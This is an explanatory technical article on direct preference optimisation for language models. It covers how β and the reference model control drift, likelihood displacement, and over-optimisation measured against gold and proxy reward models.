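# Variants of direct preference optimisation and how they control drift from the reference model

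## How does DPO use a reference model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a human annotator or an automated judge preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. To measure that change, DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and compares its probabilities for both responses with those of the model being trained. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and many variants have followed.

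DPO comes late in a model's training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. They then usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token training to example responses. The next stage is preference training, for which the standard method before DPO was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF has three steps: collect comparisons between responses, train a separate reward model to score responses, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO replaces the second and third steps with a single loss function.

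DPO spread largely because of this simplicity. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that people needed until the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 followed that year, and developers still used DPO or close variants in 2025 models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. Lambert considers DPO a way to get a solid model, though not the best one.

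### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model produces a response token by token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so all calculations use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of -50 corresponds to a probability of about 2 in 10²².

To learn from comparisons, RLHF and DPO both need a rule that connects the quality of two responses with the chance that an annotator prefers one of them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt has a numerical reward r(y), and that

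P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) - r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Only the gap matters. Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons under this rule. It then trains the language model, called the policy and written π, to maximise

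average of r(y) over the policy's responses - β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here, that is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y generated by the policy π, where π_ref is the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from the reference model can get high scores for poor text. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

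### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the same objective and finds its best policy with algebra alone. Take one prompt. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into the average of r(y) - β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing by -β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) - r(y)/β = log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), which is larger for better responses. These products do not sum to 1, so they need a normalising constant: Z, the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses. After division by Z the denominator is a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus log Z. The constant does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence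 is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and the first has a reward 1 higher than the second. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first response by e, which raises its probability to 0.73. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the second response's probability falls to about 0.00005. A larger β therefore keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference. Because the optimal policy only reweights the reference's probabilities, a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at the optimum.

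The formula is of little direct use, because Z is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by turning the formula inside out. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

This expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the reward. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a preference probability that depends only on the two models. The last step replaces the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training and adjusts its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

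loss = -log σ( β [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) - log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] ).

Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio. β times a response's log-ratio is its implicit reward, which DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. The difference between the two log-ratios is the relative margin.

Writing rewards as β log(π/π_ref) loses no generality under the Bradley-Terry model. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such family of rewards contains exactly one of this form, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. However, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under certain conditions.

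For each preference pair, the DPO loss needs the log-probabilities of both responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. The reference model stays fixed, so a developer can compute its two log-probabilities in advance. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, estimates that this reduces peak memory by about 50%. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the responses as the reference. When that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune another model on the chosen responses to bring the reference closer to the distribution that produced the data.

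### A worked example

Suppose that a pair has these log-probabilities partway through training:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | -50 | -48 | -2 |
| Policy log-probability | -45 | -53 | 8 |
| Log-ratio | 5 | -5 | 10 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |

The reference favoured the rejected response by a factor of e², or about 7. The policy now favours the chosen one. Its absolute margin, the difference between its own log-probabilities for the two responses, is 8. Losses without a reference model use this margin. The relative margin is 10, because it adds the 2 by which the reference favoured the rejected response. At β = 0.1 the modelled preference probability is σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Before training, the policy and reference were identical, so both log-ratios were 0, the modelled probability was 0.5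 and the loss was 0.69. Every pair starts from those values, however the reference ranks its two responses.

A modelled probability of 0.9 requires β times the margin to equal log 9, or about 2.2. The margin must therefore reach about 22 at β = 0.1, but only 2.2 at β = 1. A margin of 2.2 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the chosen rather than the rejected response by 9, and a margin of 22 multiplies them by about 3.5 billion. Spread over two responses of 100 tokens each, however, a margin of 22 is an average change of only 0.11 in the log-probability of each token. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

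### Why papers describe β in opposite ways

Most authors say that a large β keeps the policy near the reference model, while a small one leaves it free to move. Lambert describes β this way, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) associates a smaller β with more drift. *TrueBrief* (2026), on training small models to summarise faithfully, associates a smaller β with more aggressive updates. But He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SP²DPO* that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller values anchor the policy more tightly to the reference.

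The disagreement also affects how methods are designed. β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β from batch to batch, gives a higher β to batches with a larger average implicit reward margin, a choice that *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) calls more conservative. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that pairs with a wide gap in reward need a larger β to prevent overfitting and excessive updates. He and colleagues set β for each pair from a language model's judgement of how large and how certain the difference in quality is. They also assign a larger β to a larger gap, but to strengthen the updates rather than limit them.

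The gradient of the loss, which determines each update, accounts for both descriptions. For one pair it is

-β · σ(-β × margin) × [ gradient of log π(chosen) - gradient of log π(rejected) ].

The bracketed term in the gradient sets the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to this term. It enters only through the margin in the factor in front, so for a given pair it affects the size of the update but not its direction. The factor is largest when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss that raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one without this weighting, the resulting model answered summarisation prompts by repeating the word "when".

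β appears twice in the factor β · σ(-β × margin), once as a multiplier and once inside σ, and the two appearances have opposite effects:

| | Margin 0 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.027 |
| β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.000045 |

At the start of training, the larger β gives a gradient ten times as large as the smaller β does. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 3. By a margin of 10, the gradient for the larger β has practically vanished, while the gradient for the smaller β is still more than half its initial value. A larger β therefore strengthens updates early in training, but later acts as a brake because the gradient for a pair fades at a smaller margin.

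Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out what this implies for drift. Suppose that updates on a pair become negligible once the factor β · σ(-β × margin) falls below a small tolerance τ. Setting the factor equal to τ gives a final margin of log(β/τ - 1)/β. If β is below 2τ, the factor is under the tolerance from the start and the policy hardly moves. Above that, the final margin rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. So for a fixed learning rate, lowering β increases movement only until β reaches about 4.6τ.

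Kruzhilov confirmed this experimentally by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human preference data with plain stochastic gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. The KL divergence from the reference per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, peaked at about 1.0 at β = 0.0025, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.01 at β = 0.3. Most developers would not see the initial rise because they use Adam or a related optimiser, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant multiplier such as β largely cancels out. Kruzhilov estimates that this cancellation works well across the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2 and fails only for extremely small values. With AdamW, runs at β = 0.000001 or below stayed close to the reference, while a run at 0.001 learned clearly. In ordinary use, then, a higher β generally keeps the model closer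 to the reference, though these tests cover only lightweight fine-tuning of models with up to 4 billion parameters.

Comparing losses is also an unreliable way to choose β. The loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so two runs can have the same loss and very different margins. Kruzhilov trained one model at β = 0.01 and another at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. After six epochs their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL divergences from the reference were 0.81 and 0.28 per token. Their length-controlled win rates (the share of comparisons won before an automated judge, corrected for its bias towards long answers) differed by about 14 percentage points.

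The meaning of β is also somewhat ambiguous. The derivation above assumes that annotators' choices have a fixed amount of randomness. Kruzhilov shows that if the Bradley-Terry model divides the reward gap by a noise scale s, the β in the DPO loss equals the KL coefficient divided by s. A small β can then reflect either a weak KL penalty or noisy labels, and we cannot distinguish the two from preference data alone.

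### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters for what a penalty discourages. The RLHF objective uses reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B:

| Reference (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
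|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

In the second row, the policy almost never gives response B, which the reference gives half the time. Forward KL is high and would grow without limit as the policy's probability of B approached zero. Reverse KL could never exceed 0.69, because it averages over the policy's own responses and B is rarely among them. In the third row, the policy often gives a response that is rare under the reference, and reverse KL is the larger of the two. A reverse KL penalty therefore penalises lost variety less than new behaviour. The names vary across the literature, and Kruzhilov, for example, calls KL(π ‖ π_ref) "forward".

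DPO's first test also measured drift by reverse KL. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and plotted reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs across several methods. DPO, with β between 0.05 and 5, achieved more reward at every level of KL than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. The largest models had 6 billion parameters. Only the film-review results were plotted against KL, so the evidence that DPO gets more reward for a given amount of drift came from a small model with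 a simple, known reward. Performance on dialogue also declined slightly late in training, which led the team to ask whether DPO suffers from over-optimisation, in which further training makes responses worse.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts DPO variants by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model properties such as length bias. Five choices matter most for drift: the shape of the loss, the divergence in the underlying objective, the reference model, the preference pairs and their weights, and whether the responses come from a fixed dataset or from the policy as it trains.

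## Does the DPO loss keep the model close to its reference?

DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, but the resulting loss has no KL term. Measuring KL divergence requires responses sampled from the policy. In RLHF, the policy generates responses throughout training, and PPO subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward of each one, so a response that has become far more likely than it was under the reference immediately loses reward. DPO generates no responses during training, and its loss depends only on the relative margin of each pair.

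The model can move far from the reference without changing that margin. In the worked example above, log-ratios of 5 and -5 gave a margin of 10. Log-ratios of -20 and -30 give the same margin and the same loss, but the chosen response is then about 485 million times less likely than under the reference. The probability the pair lost has gone to other responses, which do not appear in the loss.

The link to KL therefore depends on reaching the optimum. Under the right conditions, a policy that exactly minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. These conditions are demanding. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite reward gaps, the data must cover the responses the policy could give, the policy must be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey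 of preference learning, write that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during optimisation, and give this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

### When one response always wins

If annotators always prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model requires σ(r(A) - r(B)) = 1, which no finite gap in reward satisfies. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) derive the consequence for the policy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), which is infinite for any β when the gap is infinite. The policy therefore never gives response B, whether β is 0.01 or 100. If the reference gave each response half the time, the KL divergence reaches its maximum of 0.69.

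Annotators are rarely unanimous, but a small dataset can make them seem so. If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, three independent comparisons will all favour A about half the time. A single comparison always gives an observed win rate of 0 or 1, and datasets rarely compare the same pair more than once because a language model has so many possible responses.

The shape of the loss leads to the same conclusion. At β = 0.1, the loss for a pair is 0.31 at a margin of 10, 0.007 at a margin of 50 and 0.00005 at a margin of 100. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. β only determines how soon the loss flattens out, which is the braking effect described earlier. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

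Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with a policy that chooses among only three responses. The dataset compared each pair once, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every penalty strength tested. In another test, a response that never won a comparison ended with a probability of zero, again at every penalty strength. The researchers expect the second outcome to be much more common in real data, since many responses appear only once and lose. The tests didn't involve a language model and used far more passes over the data than developers usually do, so they show what DPO tends towards with long training but not how far a model drifts from its reference in normal use.

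In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because its ideal reward gap is also infinite. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and gives finite gaps, and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model. To address this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, which gives the margin a finite target.

### Responses that the data leave out

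Finite rewards would not close another gap, which concerns responses that appear in no pair. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, illustrate it with one prompt, three possible responses and two contradictory pairs: y₁ beats y₂, and y₂ beats y₁. Take a reference that gives each response a probability of one third. The relative margin is then log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), and the total loss is

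-log σ(β × margin) - log σ(-β × margin).

This is smallest when the margin is zero, so every policy that gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability is optimal:

| Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Loss per pair | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| approaching 0, 0, 1 | 0.69 | approaching 1.10 |

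The DPO loss is the same for every policy in the table at any β, even though those near the bottom almost always give a response that no annotator has judged. A KL penalty would differ between them.

The example shows which policies the loss permits, but training won't necessarily reach them. If each response had its own adjustable score, an update on either pair would raise the score of y₁ or y₂, lower the other's by the same amount and leave that of y₃ unchanged. A policy that started at the reference would then stay near it. In a neural network, however, all responses share parameters, so an update meant for y₁ and y₂ also changes the score of y₃.

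The same reasoning extends to any finite dataset. If the model lowers the log-probability of every response in the data for a prompt by the same amount and moves the freed probability to a response outside the data, the relative margins stay the same, and so does the loss. Rafailov and colleagues state as a proposition that if the loss has a minimum and each prompt has at least one response outside the data, then under a mild algebraic condition infinitely many minima put weight on such responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues find that their own squared loss also lacks a unique minimum when the data never include one of the responses, so the logistic shape of DPO's loss is not the cause.

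A little algebra clarifies what the loss does restrain. Write z for β times the relative margin. Then

-log σ(z) = -z/2 + log(e^(z/2) + e^(-z/2)).

The first term rewards a larger margin for the winning response. The second is the same for positive and negative z, and it pulls the margin towards zero. When each response wins equally often, the first terms cancel and the second keeps the margin at zero. When one response always wins, the first term pushes the margin up with a constant slope of 1/2. The second term's opposing slope approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so the margin grows without limit. In both cases, the second term restricts only the difference between two responses in the data. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) also splits the loss into an optimiser and a regulariser that does not depend on the preference label. It traces the undetermined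 likelihoods to the regulariser, which standard DPO implicitly oversimplifies.

A real language model has too many possible responses to list them all and check where the probability goes, so Rafailov and colleagues (2024) built a tree small enough to check every path. A small recurrent network moves through the tree by choosing one of three actions at each point, much as a language model chooses its next token. They fine-tuned the network on three example paths and then trained it on a single preference between two of them, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

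All three losses tended to move a substantial share of the probability onto paths outside the data, often onto a few of them, while the paths in the preference pair could lose much of theirs. The trends were similar at all three values of β. The DPO runs were noisy. In some, the chosen path kept much of its probability, and repeated runs distributed the rest differently, as expected if many solutions fit the data equally well. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data by using one pair for the whole tree, but preference datasets for language models also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

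### Likelihood displacement

Researchers had noticed a symptom of this in real models: during DPO training, the probability of the chosen responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones, and the margin grows only because the rejected ones fall faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign when the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

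Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, the initial SFT phase, or interactions among many examples and tokens. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They gave models a statement and asked whether they agreed, with a one-token answer. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The probability of the chosen token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96:

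| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

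Much of this shift in probability is harmless, such as a move from "Yes" to "yes". But a model that learned to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes", the opposite of both. Skipping the SFT phase gave similar results, as did replacing DPO with IPO.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of this embedding and the token's own vector. A DPO update on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

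In a simplified example, each token's vector is a single number measuring how negative the word is, with -1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", the update moves the embedding by 1 - 2 = -1. This lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, so the margin between them grows as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word.

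For longer responses, similarity between hidden embeddings matters as well. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each response, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They call the result the CHES score, and a high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with each group centred on a different percentile of the score. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, though they gained probability in the groups with low scores. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the effect.

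Similar pairs are common in safety training, because a reasonably safe model often refuses in both responses. Razin and colleagues took two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and generated two responses from each to the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, which models should refuse. They labelled refusals as preferred, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

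DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse. Instead, it cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but refusals rose less than with filtering. Training on a separate dataset of human-labelled responses from varied models caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. This suggests that the falls came from pairs whose responses were too alike, although the experiment covers only small models and one narrow task.

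### Is a falling likelihood a sign of failure?

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue that a fall in the probability of chosen responses may also be a normal consequence of learning. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), is then roughly the average over the reference's own responses, which equals minus the forward KL divergence. This value starts at zero and cannot be positive, so any movement away from the reference lowers it, including movement that improves the model.

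In the earlier two-response table, for instance, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) lowers this average to -0.51, even if the response that gained probability is much better. To check whether the fall does harm, Rafailov and colleagues compared it with summary quality as judged by GPT-4. As the likelihood of the chosen responses declined, quality rose at first and then dropped. They conclude that some decline is necessary for improvement under the standard training procedure. Razin and colleagues partly agree, since DPO's success at general instruction following suggests that displacement is often benign there.

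The argument assumes that the reference closely matches the distribution of chosen responses, which a brief round of SFT achieves only approximately. The likelihood of chosen responses also does not fall in every dataset, since it rose for the pairs with low CHES scores. The most important limit is that the argument concerns an average over chosen responses and does not determine which responses gain probability. The refusal experiment turned out badly because the probability went to responses that complied with harmful requests. A developer who monitors only the loss, or only the chosen likelihood, could not tell that case from a benign one.

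### Errors that more data cannot fix

More preference pairs would reduce the gaps in coverage, but some of the derivation's assumptions can fail even with unlimited data. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error: too little data, a model with too little capacity, and preferences that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

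Preferences can be consistently ordered and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the model, each figure corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and annotators should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three figures. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by adding the log-odds around the triangle from A to B to C and back to A, which here gives 1 + 1 - 1.1 = 0.9. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the model holds. Their bounds show that a larger network can reduce the error from limited capacity but leaves the error from the mismatch unchanged.

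This mismatch does not by itself weaken DPO's KL constraint relative to RLHF's. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite and RLHF uses those rewards.

The two methods do differ when the model's capacity is limited. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, but a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest available approximation to the true rewards, and that which approximation is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

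In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference gives each the same probability. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(-θ) and 1. It can therefore raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second, which is the best one. Nearly all the data compare the first response with the third, whose reward is 1 lower, so DPO makes βθ close to 1.

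At β = 10, this means θ = 0.1. The probability of the best response falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with accurate rewards would instead move θ to about -0.05 and raise the average reward to about 2.02. DPO would do the same if most of the data compared the first response with the second. The labels in this example are free of sampling error and the reference covers every response, so neither more annotation nor better coverage would help. The policy moved in the wrong direction even though it stayed close to the reference, with a KL divergence of about 0.003.

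Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response and penalises corrections that would alter the RLHF solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The extra flexibility in fitting the data, rather than the geometric argument, may explain part of that gain. The argument strictly applies only when β is large and the policy barely moves.

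The reference can also keep a policy from changing as much as it should. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* examines pairs for which the reference strongly favours the rejected response, as it did by a factor of e² in the earlier worked example. If the true reward gap is 1 and β is 1, the optimal policy shifts the log-odds by only 1, from -2 to -1, and still gives the rejected response about 2.7 times as often as the chosen one. The DPO loss still falls, because it depends on improvement relative to the reference. By the time the policy favours neither response, the gradient factor has dropped to about a quarter of its initial value, so further progress is slow.

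Yang and colleagues treat this as a case where DPO and RLHF differ. However, they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response here, and they regard that as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The example is better evidence that the penalty can be too strong for a particular pair than that DPO no longer applies it. The DPO loss can thus restrain a model too much on a pair in the data while barely restraining it on responses outside the data.

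Even ordinary training practice departs from the derivation. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that the constraints in any real training run obscure DPO's equivalence to RLHF with an optimal reward. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the examples of early stopping and weight decay, which keeps parameters small. The derivation relies on the formula for the best of all possible policies. If training can reach only some policies, the best of those generally does not follow the formula, so β times its log-ratio is no longer the reward it optimises.

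Kong and colleagues respond by deriving DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem instead of from RLHF. This justifies the loss even under the constraints, but it does not provide the missing KL guarantee. *New Desiderata* adds that DPO's regularisation is too uniform, so the minimiser cannot always preserve the reference's performance where the reference is strong while improving on it elsewhere.

These same constraints prevent much of the drift. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to curb DPO's overfitting, and when preferences look unanimous, the loss has no finite minimiser. A low learning rate and a short run may therefore matter as much as β in keeping a DPO model near its reference.

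## What does over-optimisation look like without a reward model?

The derivation of DPO doesn't show how far a model can drift from the reference before its responses get worse, so researchers have had to measure this. They did so first for RLHF, where a separate reward model makes the problem easier to see.

### A proxy reward and a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from human annotators, so they treated a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

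They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases they plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's average reward set to zero, the curves they fitted were

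PPO: R(d) = d(a - b log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a - b d).

The constants a and b come from the measurements, and b has nothing to do with DPO's β. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the PPO curve gives these values:

| d | KL | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

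For any positive a and b, this curve returns to zero when KL reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. The team chose it using values of n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10).

Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. The size of the policy mattered less, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping in that it did not change the gold reward at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so they advise against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimised. The same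 caution applies to comparisons between DPO and its variants.

Later work helps to explain the square root. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K can raise the average reward by at most s√(2K). The average reward can therefore rise by at most two standard deviations at a KL of 2, and by at most four at a KL of 8.

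The preference data also limit the achievable reward. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and carry no information about the rest. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 2M rewards grows only with the square root of log M. Once the KL divergence from the reference model exceeds roughly log M, further drift cannot raise this limit, but it gives the proxy's errors more influence.

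Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward was nearly linear in √log M, which grows by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in log M was about as good. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the reference model and did not train a policy, so they do not show how close DPO comes to either ceiling.

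### The same hump appears with DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so it might have avoided this pattern. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared it with two related methods, SLiC and IPO. All three losses depend only on z, which is β times the relative margin. The DPO loss keeps falling as z grows, while the SLiC loss, max(0, 1 - z), is zero once z reaches 1. The IPO loss, (z - 1)², is lowest at z = 1, so it penalises larger margins as well as smaller ones.

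The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using each loss at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. The data were 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Every model first had SFT on the same task, then one epoch of preference training. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order to cancel out position bias.

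For all three losses, win rates were highest in runs that moved a moderate distance d from the reference, and lower in runs that hardly moved or moved far. At small values of β, most runs reached their best win rate after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept rising.

At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The exact timing is uncertain because the main plots include only four intermediate checkpoints per run.

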